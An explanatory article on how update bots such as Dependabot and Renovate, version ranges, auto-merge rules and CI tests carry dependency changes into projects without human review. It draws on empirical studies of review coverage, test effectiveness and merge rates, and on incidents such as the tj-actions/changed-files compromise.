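# How automatic merging and dependency-update bots carry code changes past human review

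## How a code change reaches a project and where a person is meant to check it

Software developers usually build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for reuse. Maintainers keep changing these packages to fix faults and add features. Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate propose the changes to projects that use the packages. Auto-merge, a setting that accepts a proposed change once conditions such as passing tests are met, can then add them to a project with no further human action. AI systems now write and review some of these changes. A line of code can therefore reach many other projects without anyone except its author reading it.

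Suppose a few volunteers maintain a small JavaScript package called tidy-dates, which converts the dates people type into one standard format. A theatre uses the package in its booking website. A contributor notices that it rejects 29 February even in leap years, and writes a four-line fix.

### From an edit to a merge

The code of tidy-dates is kept in a repository, which stores files and the history of changes to them. A repository can hold several parallel lines of work, called branches, and the maintainers make their releases from the main branch. The contributor edits a separate branch, so the main branch does not change yet.

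To get the repair into the main branch, the contributor opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, collaborators comment on particular lines and the author revises the change before anyone merges it, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

Opening the pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the proposed code. One test might give tidy-dates the text "1 May 2026" and compare the result with the right answer, so it would fail if the repair had broken ordinary dates. But tests only catch faults that somebody thought to test for, and the old tests all passed while tidy-dates was rejecting 29 February. *Source*, part of the public security standard Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), includes automated tests among its example controls because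 they prevent errors and reduce the load on people. It lists expert review as a separate control.

The maintainers can also set a required approval, a rule that blocks merging until a set number of accepted reviewers approve. By default, the rule does not apply to administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, so a maintainer with administrator rights can merge unapproved work unless the team removes that exemption. Once the reviewers approve and the tests pass, a maintainer merges the repair, or GitHub merges it automatically if someone has turned on auto-merge.

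### From a release to an installation

The merge doesn't change anything for the theatre yet. The maintainers of tidy-dates first have to publish a new version to a registry, a public server from which other projects install packages. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, and Python developers use PyPI.

Each version has a three-part number. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, maintainers raise the last part (patch) for a repair that stays compatible with existing uses, the middle part (minor) for a compatible new feature, and the first part (major) for a change that may break projects relying on the old behaviour. The leap-year repair therefore turns tidy-dates 2.3.0 into 2.3.1. Once 2.3.1 is published, nobody may change its contents, and any correction needs a new number. The number reflects the publisher's own judgement of the change, and a publisher can lie. *Pinning Is Futile*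 (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that attackers often present a harmful update as a patch release so that it spreads as far as possible.

Publishing can also run without a person, as a CI job that builds the package and uploads it. An ordinary upload to npm makes the version available to everyone immediately. On 22 May 2026, GitHub made an optional checkpoint generally available (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). With it, the upload waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it and confirms their identity with a second factor, such as a code from a device. This proves that a person was present but not that they read anything, since inspecting the files is optional and, according to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages in one batch with a single identity check.

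The theatre's website is a downstream project of tidy-dates, meaning a project that uses it, and tidy-dates is one of the website's dependencies, the outside code that it needs in order to build or run. A file in the theatre's repository lists these dependencies and states which versions of each are acceptable. In npm's notation the entry for tidy-dates could take any of these forms:

| Entry | Versions accepted | Accepts 2.3.1? |
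|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 only | No |
| ~2.3.0 | 2.3.0 up to, but not including, 2.4.0 | Yes |
| ^2.3.0 | 2.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0 | Yes |

The entries with a symbol are version ranges. When npm works out what to install from scratch, it picks the newest version in the range. By default, npm writes the widest of these three forms when a developer adds a dependency.

A lockfile fixes the choice of version. It records the exact version of every installed package, with a checksum of its contents, so that colleagues, test servers and the live website all install identical code, according to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation. With 2.3.0 in its lockfile, the theatre keeps installing that version until a person or a program updates the file. The lockfile protects only the theatre's own project, because a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it, as He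 and colleagues note. Version 12 of npm ignores even the special lockfile that some publishers used to ship inside their packages.

That limit matters because a project chooses few of its dependencies itself. Suppose tidy-dates uses another package, month-names, for the names of the months in forty languages. For the theatre, month-names is a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of a dependency. The files of tidy-dates set the range of month-names versions allowed, and the theatre doesn't control those files. A study by He and colleagues sampled 10,000 fairly popular and active GitHub projects that use npm. The median project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in the software it shipped or ran. With development tools included, the medians were 23 and 848.

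### What a human reviewer contributes

Programmers most often say they review code to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), compared that aim with practice at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered their survey, 44% ranked finding defects first. The researchers sorted 570 comments from real reviews and found that 14% were about defects and 29% were about things like readability and unused code. Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, and five were about security. One senior developer recalled reviews where someone had commented on the formatting but missed a security problem.

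Reviewers at Microsoft told the researchers that the hardest part of review was understanding why the author had made the change. Unfamiliar code made this harder. Of those surveyed, 91% said they took longer to review files they did not know, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. These findings come from one company, before AI wrote much code, but the same difficulty applies to dependencies. A developer at the theatre who opens the new code of tidy-dates is reading somebody else's project, perhaps for the first time.

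A reviewer can also judge intent, which tests seldom measure. Suppose a change to tidy-dates sent every visitor's date of birth to an outside server. It could pass every test of date conversion, but a person who read the line would ask what it was for. The strictest level in SLSA's *Source* requirements relies on this kind of judgement. Two trusted persons, defined as humans, must agree to each change to a protected branch, so that nobody can subvert the organisation's purpose alone. They must approve the final text, including any edits made during review. But the standard also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from such a policy, and it gives Dependabot as an example.

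Approving a change also makes someone accountable for it. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) treated accountability among colleagues as something like a social contract. When an AI model did the reviewing, they were accountable only to their own professional standards. Under the *AI Coding Assistants* rules for the kernel of the Linux operating system, an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A human submitter must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also expected human reviewers to remain responsible, several of them for legal or organisational reasons.

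*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that people reading changes on a screen provide no genuine assurance, that waiting for them delays delivery, and that coding agents meet the goals of review at least as well. The comment counts from Microsoft lend some support to its doubts about how well people find defects. But the four goals it lists are finding defects, enforcing standards, sharing knowledge and keeping the team informed. It leaves out accountability, which a better record at finding bugs would not provide.

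### Update bots and coding agents

An update bot checks the registry at intervals and opens a pull request when a newer version appears, so nobody at the theatre has to watch for releases such as tidy-dates 2.3.1. The pull request typically changes a version number and the matching lines of the lockfile. The four repaired lines, which the bot did not write, are in another project's repository. According to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*, Renovate leaves transitive dependencies to the package manager, the program that installs packages. A new version of month-names can therefore enter the theatre's lockfile during an update to something else.

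A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes code and can open pull requests by itself. If someone complains that tidy-dates rejects 29 February, an agent can find the fault, edit the files, run the tests and propose the fix. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that AI-written changes are typically larger than a person's and spread over more files. They also give a reviewer little sign of which parts are risky. An agent without tight limits can also install packages and run commands as it works, so it may bring in other people's code as well as its own.

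### Four ways a change arrives unread

Version 2.3.1 can enter the theatre's website in four ways without anyone at the theatre reading it, and the sections below describe each one.

A version range can let a new release into a project with no pull request for anyone to review. If the theatre's file accepts tidy-dates ^2.3.0 and the repository has no lockfile, the next fresh installation fetches 2.3.1. The same thing happens when somebody deletes the lockfile and generates a new one. Replacing the range with an exact number prevents automatic updates to tidy-dates but not to its dependency month-names. A simulation by He and colleagues fixed the exact version of every direct dependency in 20,000 packages and projects. The median number of links in the dependency tree that would still accept new versions automatically fell only from 65 to 60.

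A rule can merge a code change once its tests pass. The update bot opens a pull request, CI checks that a booking form, for example, still works, and auto-merge then merges the change. The developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, handle certain Dependabot updates this way and, in *Manage dependencies with Dependabot*, tell their teams to do so whenever possible. The pull request is a record of the change that anyone can read before the merge, but nobody is required to.

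A machine can approve a code change. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) examines an arrangement developers already use, in which one AI model drafts code and another inspects it. If a repository accepts the second model's verdict as its required approval, the change can pass review without any person seeing it.

A person can approve a dependency update without reading it, and the repository will show the same name and approval as it would after a careful review. For an unfamiliar package, *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* tells the reviewer to compare the code of the old and new versions, look for oddities such as encoded text or requests to outside domains, and check that the version exists in the registry. Few people will do all that for a pull request that changes one number. GOV.UK's developers also concede that human review "may not offer significant security benefits".

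Three of these gaps can also occur earlier, in the tidy-dates repository itself, where a rule, a machine or an inattentive maintainer may let the contributor's edit through. A version range can then bring the edit into the theatre's project without anyone but the contributor having read it.

Version ranges and merging by rule both predate AI agents. In npm projects, He and colleagues trace the use of ranges back to 2011. Developers were also letting update bots merge changes that passed tests before coding agents could open pull requests.

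## How update bots find a new version and propose it

GitHub owns Dependabot and offers it on every repository. Renovate is a separate open-source program that also works on other hosting sites, such as GitLab. Dependabot is more widely used than Renovate on GitHub. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of dependency-management activity there.

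### From a new release to a pull request

The theatre's developers switch on Dependabot's version updates by adding a configuration file to their repository. They specify in this file where the manifest is, which lists the project's dependencies, and whether the bot should check for new versions daily, weekly or monthly. At each check, the bot reads the manifest and looks up the listed packages in the registry.

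The newest version of a dependency may not suit the project. Dependabot looks for the latest version that fits the project's other dependencies, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that publishes open data about software. If the theatre's calendar widget works only with tidy-dates 2, the bot should not propose tidy-dates 3. Renovate has separate rules for each style of version number. In an example from its documentation, a project uses python:3.10-alpine, a ready-made system image that combines Python with a small edition of Linux. The registry also offers python:3.11, but Renovate picks python:3.11-alpine, which keeps the small edition of Linux.

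Renovate changes the version in the manifest directly but leaves the lockfile to the package manager. As Renovate's *Use Cases* describes it, the bot would change 2.3.0 to 2.3.1 in the theatre's manifest, then run npm's install command, which would rewrite the lockfile. Renovate then saves both files as a commit, a recorded set of changes, and opens a pull request.

The pull request normally starts CI. To test tidy-dates 2.3.1, the CI server has to install and run it, so the new code runs on one of the theatre's machines before anyone decides whether to accept it. If that machine holds passwords or access keys, harmful code could take them even if the reviewer later rejects the pull request.

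### Version updates and security updates

Dependabot opens some pull requests, called version updates, only because a newer version exists. It opens others, called security updates, when someone has published a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) in the version the project uses and a fixed version is available.

According to GitHub's *Dependabot security updates*, a security update goes to the lowest version that contains the fix, while a version update goes to the latest. Suppose tidy-dates 2.3.0 has a vulnerability, the maintainers fixed it in 2.3.4, and the newest version is 2.9.0. The security update proposes 2.3.4, which brings in less new code than 2.9.0 would. Dependabot also waits three days by default before it proposes a version update, but it does not delay security updates.

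A vulnerability may be in a transitive dependency such as month-names. In npm projects, Dependabot can also update tidy-dates, which depends on month-names, if that is the only way to get a fixed version. In other languages' package systems, Dependabot cannot fix a transitive dependency if the package that depends on it must also change.

By default, Renovate opens a separate pull request for each dependency and keeps major versions apart from smaller updates. A team can group updates instead, for example by putting all minor and patch versions into one pull request. Dependabot can group security updates too, but never mixes them with version updates. Grouping reduces interruptions, but each pull request brings in code from several outside projects. Companies with many repositories can keep their Renovate settings in one central repository, and an edit there takes effect immediately in all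 the repositories that use those settings.

A lockfile refresh can change even more, because the package manager rebuilds the whole lockfile from the version ranges, including entries for packages that the manifest does not list. Renovate offers this as an optional setting called lock file maintenance. The manifest may not change, and the reviewer may have to review hundreds of lines of version numbers and checksums.

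### What the reviewer sees

For the leap-year repair, the theatre's reviewer would see something like this, with the checksums shortened:

```
package.json
-  "tidy-dates": "2.3.0"
+  "tidy-dates": "2.3.1"

package-lock.json
-  "version": "2.3.0",
-  "integrity": "sha512-Xk81..."
+  "version": "2.3.1",
+  "integrity": "sha512-p0Tz..."
```

Lines with a plus sign replace the lines with a minus sign. A reader cannot tell from the checksum, also called a hash, what the package does. The four repaired lines of tidy-dates do not appear in the diff. If a project keeps full copies of its dependencies in its own repository, however, Dependabot's pull request replaces the copied code itself, so the diff shows the changed lines.

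The bot adds a description with the package's release notes and changelog. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*, the reviewer should check that the tests pass, read those notes and merge. The notes help the reviewer judge whether an update will break the booking form, but the package's publisher writes them. An attacker who took over the publisher's account could describe a password-stealing version as a leap-year fix.

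Some Dependabot pull requests also carry a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs that passed when other public projects made the same update. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied Dependabot in 1,823 popular and active GitHub projects and found a known score on only 3.4% of its pull requests. Developers seemed to heed the scores that existed, merging 80% of the updates that scored 100% and 30% of those that scored below 80%. But the score only measures breakage, so a harmful version of a date-conversion package could score 100% if it still converted dates correctly.

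A careful reviewer could read the changes in the tidy-dates repository and might still miss something, because the package in the registry is a separate copy that can contain other files. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, compared the two copies for 24,944 updates to widely used packages. In 20.1% of the updates, the registry's copy had at least one file that the repository lacked. The figure was about 34% for both npm and PyPI. Many of these files were there for innocent reasons. Some JavaScript developers, for instance, write in a related language and publish an automatic translation. But attackers have also put harmful code in the registry's copy that was not in the repository.

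### How much of the code anyone had reviewed

The theatre's reviewer might assume that someone at tidy-dates had already checked the new code. Imtiaz and Williams measured how often that is true. Their program, Depdive, compares two successive versions of a package, traces each changed line to the commit that introduced it, and looks on GitHub for evidence that a second person had checked that commit. The evidence could be a GitHub review, a record from an outside review tool, or the fact that one account had written the commit and another had merged or committed it.

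The researchers took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and examined each package's latest ten updates, mostly as of December 2021. In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. All of the changed code had been reviewed in 11.0% of the updates, some of it in 52.5% and none of it in 36.5%.

| Registry | Updates measured | Median share of code reviewed | Fully reviewed | Not reviewed at all |
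|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 5,861 | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 6,293 | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 5,309 | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 7,147 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

Updates tended to have either very high or very low code review coverage. Large organisations such as Google usually reviewed everything. In small projects, maintainers often reviewed outsiders' contributions but not their own or each other's. Across the four registries, 29.7% of packages had no reviewed code in any of the updates measured.

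These figures could be too low or too high. Depdive couldn't detect reviews outside GitHub, and it had to leave out translated files, which are especially common on npm. Some of the unreviewed commits changed only documentation or settings. But npm's median was only 6.1% even among updates where the two copies matched. The figures could also be too high because the test for review was lenient. Almost a third of the commits that passed did so only because one account had opened the pull request and another had merged it, which does not prove that anybody read the code. Depdive even counted a Dependabot pull request as reviewed if a person merged it, and two maintainers objected to that.

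Imtiaz and Williams also sent individual reports to the maintainers of 945 packages. Of the 96 who replied, 83% agreed at least partly with the analysis of their package. Only 12.5% said they always required review, and 28.2% said they rarely or never did. Eight maintainers objected that the measure made no sense for them because they worked alone.

The data show that popularity is poor evidence of review. They are from before AI agents wrote much code, so the shares may be different now.

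### Pinning to an exact commit

CI often runs other people's code. Developers on GitHub define CI jobs in files called workflows, which can call actions, ready-made steps that other people publish. A workflow can refer to an action by a tag, which is a label such as v5, or by a commit hash, a long string that identifies one commit. The action's owner can move a tag to different code at any time, but a hash always refers to the same code. Using the hash in the workflow is called pinning the action.

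In March 2025, an attacker moved the existing tags of the action tj-actions/changed-files to harmful code that exposed passwords and access keys. More than 23,000 repositories used the action, according to a security advisory on Ecosyste.ms. Workflows that referred to it by tag fetched the harmful code on their next run, with no pull request. A workflow pinned to an earlier commit would have kept running the old code. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told organisations to check every use of the action between 12 and 15 March.

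GitHub (2025) recommends pinning actions to a commit, and since August 2025 has let administrators require it. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that only 6.3% pinned any action to a commit, while 93.7% used tags for at least one.

A bot can undo the protection that pinning provides. *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026), a policy from the web development company Lullabot, recommends pinning every action as a complete defence against attacks like the one on tj-actions. But the policy also has Renovate replace the hash whenever the tag moves. If an attacker moves the tag, Renovate will propose the attacker's commit. The defence then depends on a reviewer, who sees one string of 40 letters and digits replace another. If auto-merge is on, the pin only delays the harmful code until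 the bot next checks for updates and the tests pass.

Something similar happened during the tj-actions attack. In the discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, a Renovate maintainer said from memory that the bot began proposing updates to the compromised action, as it would for any outdated dependency. Some projects had auto-merge turned on for such updates, although Renovate leaves it off by default. The attacker had also forged the harmful commit to look like Renovate's work.

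Projects that had pinned the harmful commit were slower to recover, because their workflows would keep calling it until somebody edited the workflow. Workflows that used tags needed no edit once the tags pointed to safe code again, according to the advisory on Ecosyste.ms.

Pinning still has some value when a bot maintains the pins, because the new commit arrives in a pull request that a person can hold back, whereas a moved tag leaves no trace in the project that uses it. Bots also bring in fixes for faulty actions. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that Dependabot had been used in 69.2% of the workflow histories examined, and counts this as a contribution to security. That is reasonable for known faults, but a bot that follows tags cannot distinguish a fix from an attack.

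For ordinary packages, pinning can fail even without a bot. *Pinning Is Futile* (He et al.) simulated a year of updates to npm projects. Pinning direct dependencies gave no protection against harmful updates, and could even increase the risk, for projects with 498 or more direct and transitive dependencies. These projects made up 26% of the repositories studied. Coordinated pinning looked more promising, since harmful updates would spread nearly 30% less on average if 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their own dependencies.

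### Why projects use the bots

Projects that do not update their dependencies keep running code with flaws that attackers can look up. *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*, by Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, cites earlier research in which 69% of the developers surveyed did not know that their projects had vulnerable dependencies. Mohayeji and colleagues followed 4,195 Dependabot security updates in 978 active JavaScript projects. Developers merged 57% of them, mostly within several days. When developers turned an update down, they usually fixed the vulnerability by hand, which often took up to several months. This comparison probably overstates the bot's advantage, since developers may have turned down the updates that were hardest to make.

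Bots also keep projects closer to the newest versions. The Dependabot study by He and colleagues measured this as technical lag, the number of days between the release of the version in use and the release of the newest one, averaged across a project's direct dependencies. Across 613 npm projects, the mean lag was 49 days when they adopted Dependabot and 25 days three months later. The lag had already fallen from 74 days in the three months before adoption, so the bot did not cause the whole decline. After allowing for that trend, the researchers still found a sudden drop of about 31 days at adoption, though part of it might have come from teams clearing their backlog when they installed the bot.

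The security argument applies most directly to a small share of the bot's work. Only 6.9% of the 540,665 Dependabot pull requests that He and colleagues collected replaced a version with a known vulnerability. The rest brought in new code without removing any published flaw, although some may have removed undisclosed ones. A project could therefore accept security updates quickly, be more cautious about version updates, and still keep most of the protection against known vulnerabilities.

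### The volume of pull requests

Use of the bots has grown greatly. GitHub announced the first million merged Dependabot pull requests in *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* (2019). In the year to September 2026 the number passed 30 million, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual Octoverse report. In the previous year's report, 846,000 repositories had Dependabot configured, 137% more than the year before, according to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*. Only a minority of popular projects use version updates. Tanaka and colleagues found a Dependabot configuration file in 17% of 9,165 of the most-starred repositories on GitHub, as of May 2026. The only figure for Renovate comes from an undated description on SourceForge, which mentions more than 500,000 repositories.

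Many of these pull requests go unread or unanswered. An open index by Ecosyste.ms lists about 10.7 million Dependabot pull requests in 1.5 million repositories, and people or programs merged only 9% of them. The projects that He and colleagues studied merged about 70%, and half of the routine updates they merged went in within about four hours. The rates probably differ because the researchers included only active projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, while the index covers open-source projects generally, many of which may have no active maintainer.

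Maintainers complained about the volume of automated pull requests before Dependabot became common. In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin studied Greenkeeper, an earlier bot for npm projects. According to Tanaka and colleagues' summary of the study, projects that used automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without such tools, but merged only about a third of the pull requests. Developers feared that updates would break their code, and some grew so tired of the notifications that they ignored them all.

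Dependabot's higher merge rate in active projects suggests that developers came to trust bots more, but the workload remained. The median project in the study by He and colleagues had received 204 Dependabot pull requests, and some had received thousands. Of the developers surveyed, 31% agreed that the bot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. Developers' later changes to their settings point to fatigue. In 336 projects, they made the bot check for updates less often. When they changed the limit on open pull requests more than three months after adoption, they lowered it in nearly two-thirds of cases.

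Of the 1,823 projects, 206 removed Dependabot, and 122 of these moved to Renovate. Only 27 of the 206 recorded their reasons. Nine complained about too many notifications and seven about having no way to group updates, a feature Dependabot has since added. Three left because Dependabot had no auto-merge of its own.

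## Merging automatically when the tests pass

A team that receives hundreds of update pull requests can let a program merge the routine ones. Most teams that publish their merge rules make the program check that the update bot opened the pull request, that the update is small, and that the tests passed.

### The merge rule

For the theatre, the rule might look like this:

```
when a pull request opens:
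    if its author is not Dependabot, leave it for a person
    if the update is major, leave it for a person
    otherwise, turn on auto-merge

when every required check has passed:
    merge
```

Dependabot opens a pull request to update tidy-dates from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1, a patch release. If the booking form's tests pass in CI, the update merges into the main branch without anyone at the theatre knowing. An update to 3.0.0, a major release, would be left for a person to handle.

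The rule does not check the code in tidy-dates. The program determines the size of the update from the version number, so an attacker who controls the package can meet the second condition by labelling a harmful version as a patch.

The last condition is also weaker than it sounds, because GitHub waits only for the checks that the team has marked as required. If the theatre has a test for refunds but hasn't marked it as required, an update can merge even when that test fails. Nais' *Dependabot with auto-merge*, a guide for users of a software platform built by Norway's welfare administration, includes a script that makes a check named "test" required but doesn't require a review.

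Teams adjust the rule to their tolerance for risk. Cancer Research UK (CRUK) automatically merges only minor and patch updates, and warns that breakage is more likely if the bot has not opened a pull request for each minor version. The Nais guide also leaves major updates to a person, except for updates to GitHub Actions, which are merged automatically regardless of size. That exception is hard to justify on security grounds, since actions run inside CI and often have access to passwords and keys.

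GOV.UK's rule is stricter. According to *govuk-dependabot-merger*, the documentation for its merging program, the program runs once a day, except at weekends and on bank holidays, and handles only repositories whose teams have opted in. It skips any pull request whose main CI workflow has failed and, by default, any that updates an external dependency. Teams can set different limits for individual packages.

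GOV.UK started with an even tighter rule: its program refused any pull request that also changed a transitive dependency missing from the team's approved list. *Ignore subdependencies* (2023), a record of the decision to drop that rule, reports that the program merged only one pull request in its first three months. Bundler, the package manager for Ruby, normally updates several transitive dependencies along with the package the developer requested, so GOV.UK's developers stopped checking the transitive ones. If the theatre did the same, its approval of tidy-dates would also let in a new version of month-names.

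### GitHub's auto-merge, project workflows and Renovate

GitHub's own auto-merge works on one pull request at a time. Someone with permission to merge turns it on, and GitHub merges the pull request once the required checks pass and the required approvals are given. That person has at least opened the pull request's page, but may have done so only to turn on auto-merge.

A project can also write a workflow that turns on auto-merge, so that nobody has to do it by hand. *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, a blog post by an engineer who set this up in about a dozen repositories at work, prints the whole workflow, which is a few dozen lines long. It checks which account opened the pull request, looks up the size of the update, approves the pull request, and turns on GitHub's auto-merge for minor and patch updates. This simple machine approval can satisfy a rule that requires an approval before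 merging. The workflow approves major updates too, but somebody still has to merge them.

Renovate has auto-merge built in, so a team can use it without a workflow and turn it on for everything, for particular packages or for certain sizes of update. Renovate can also work without pull requests. It tests the update on a branch and merges it directly if the tests pass. It opens a pull request only if the tests fail or take too long. A successful update then appears only as a new commit on the main branch, and nobody can object beforehand. A company with central Renovate settings can turn on auto-merge everywhere with a single edit.

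### How Dependabot lost its own auto-merge

The original Dependabot could merge its own pull requests without involving a developer, according to Mohayeji and colleagues. It launched in 2017, and GitHub bought it in 2019. In June 2020 GitHub released a new Dependabot built into its site, and in August 2021 it shut down the old one.

The new Dependabot had no auto-merge. *No Auto Merge* (2021), a page on a personal website, reproduces a reply from January 2021 to a user who had asked for the feature. The unnamed respondent wrote that it was not planned for the foreseeable future, because someone could use it to "quickly propagate a malicious package across the ecosystem", and advised users always to verify their dependencies before merging. The Dependabot study by He and colleagues attributes the same refusal and reason to GitHub.

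A study by He and colleagues grouped the requests of 84 developers and found that 19 wanted auto-merge, the third most common request. Many of them understood the danger. One argued that auto-merge would only do what already happened when they merged update pull requests by hand. Another said they merged about 60 updates a day and could not tell whether hackers had published any of them. This developer wanted some authority to employ people to check new versions.

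Projects rebuilt auto-merge with their own workflows or with outside apps. GitHub then restricted the workflows that Dependabot's pull requests trigger, which could stop these tools from working in public repositories. Several projects that already had complaints about Dependabot dropped it after this change. The workflows in the Nais guide and the blog post explicitly request permission to write to the repository.

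Until January 2026, a developer could tell Dependabot to merge an update by commenting "@dependabot merge". GitHub then withdrew that command and directed users to its general merging features, including its APIs. Dependabot's settings have no auto-merge option because GitHub refused to add one, but any project can still set up auto-merge by adding a short file.

### How many updates merge this way

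He et al. found that outside automation had merged more than 40,000 of the Dependabot pull requests in their sample, or 8.17%. The projects merged about 70% of all Dependabot pull requests, so roughly one merge in nine was automatic. Of the 3,921 Dependabot configurations the researchers examined, 56.2% set the bot to check for new versions daily and 7% monthly. A project that combined daily checks with auto-merge could take in a new version within about a day of its release.

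These data end in February 2022, before Dependabot had its default three-day wait. Tanaka and colleagues still relied on both figures in September 2026.

The rule of merging when the tests pass probably applied to more merges than the 8.17% suggests, because people follow it too. In the survey by He and colleagues, 85% of developers agreed that they respond quickly to a Dependabot pull request if they can merge it safely. The researchers say developers commonly merge at once when the tests pass and update by hand when they fail. One developer almost never looked at the pull requests, because the project had tests and 99.99% of the pull requests merged automatically.

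*Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined nf-core, a community that maintains data-analysis software for scientists. The community merged 98.5% of Renovate's pull requests, half of them within about ten hours, and 72.1% of Dependabot's. The study does not separate automatic merges from manual ones. In *From Lag to Lightning* (2025), Netflix engineers Perez Alcolea and Chipman described a system that puts the latest dependency versions into use across thousands of repositories within hours, with no human step.

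### What a passing test run shows

The rule depends on the project's tests catching bad updates. Hejderup and Gousios (2021) checked how often they do in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* They chose 521 Java projects on GitHub that displayed quality badges, a sign that the developers took testing seriously. For each project, they listed the functions in outside packages that its code could call, then ran the tests and recorded which ones were reached.

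In the median project, the tests reached 58% of the functions that the project called directly. When the researchers included functions in transitive dependencies, the figure fell to about 20%. These figures may be somewhat low because the researchers may have counted calls that never happen in practice.

The researchers then planted small faults in the dependencies, for example by swapping a "greater than" for a "not equal" or a plus sign for a division sign. They produced 1.1 million altered versions for 262 of the projects and ran the projects' tests against them. On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. In a quarter of the projects, the tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies.

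Even these results overstate how well the tests catch faults, because Hejderup and Gousios planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran. On average, the tests reached 55% of the functions called directly. If they catch 47% of the faults in the functions they reach, they would catch about a quarter of the faults spread across all the directly called functions. This is a rough estimate, since the two averages come from different sets of projects.

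A test can also run a function without checking its result. *FIKA* (2026) points out that some tests call outside code only incidentally, while testing something else. Among the Java projects it examined, tests reached 70% of the places where GraphHopper, a route planner, calls outside packages, but only 32% of those in Flink, a data-processing system.

Tests can miss many faults even in a project's own code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in three widely used Python packages as a deliberately harsh trial. The packages' own tests caught 30–57% of the faults in SciPy, 21–41% in pandas, and 14–34% in Qiskit. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which test failures counted as a catch.

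Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real Dependabot pull requests from April 2020, spending one to four hours reading the changed code in each. They judged four of the updates unsafe, and the projects' tests had missed three of them. The sample is tiny, but the result is in line with the results from the planted faults.

Their alternative was Uppdatera, a program that compares the old and new versions of a package to find which functions changed, then checks whether the project's code can reach any of them. Uppdatera caught 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in transitive ones. Among the 22 real updates, it caught every unsafe one but raised seven false alarms, mostly because it could not distinguish harmless refactoring from changes in what the code does. Adding it to the merge rule would give a team more pull requests to check by hand.

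### Breaking changes in small updates

The rule lets minor and patch updates through on the assumption that publishers number their versions correctly, which they often fail to do. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites a study of Maven, a package system for Java, in which 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases contained at least one breaking change. The review also reports that the problem has become less common since 2005.

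A breaking change harms a project only if the project uses the part that changed. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) tested updates to the outdated dependencies of 18,415 Java packages and found that 11.58% of the updates contained a breaking change that affected the package using the dependency. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites research in which most upgrades followed the version-numbering rules and only a minority of users were affected by breaking changes.

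CI is good at catching the most obvious breakages. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) used 157 updates that stopped Java projects from compiling, or turning their source code into a program that can run. Of these, 63 were minor and three were patches, so 42% would have met the size condition, but their failed builds would still have blocked the merges.

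A change in behaviour is harder to catch because the program still builds and runs. Suppose a new version of tidy-dates read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. Unless a test included an ambiguous date, the theatre's website would appear to work normally but book people in for the wrong night. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study in which behaviour changes made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that npm maintainers had marked.

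*I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) found that npm packages broke other projects with minor and patch releases, sometimes through an indirect dependency that the affected developers might never have heard of. Tests reach indirect dependencies least, and according to the 2026 review, 57.8% of the breaking changes that caused failures in one study came from them.

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 report from Spotify that an automated upgrade passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

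When an update fails the tests, the merge rule leaves it for a person, but AI models have started to do some of that work. GitLab (2026) released a beta feature that updates a vulnerable dependency and, if the build breaks, has an AI model edit the project's own code until the tests pass. GitLab says the feature never merges on its own.

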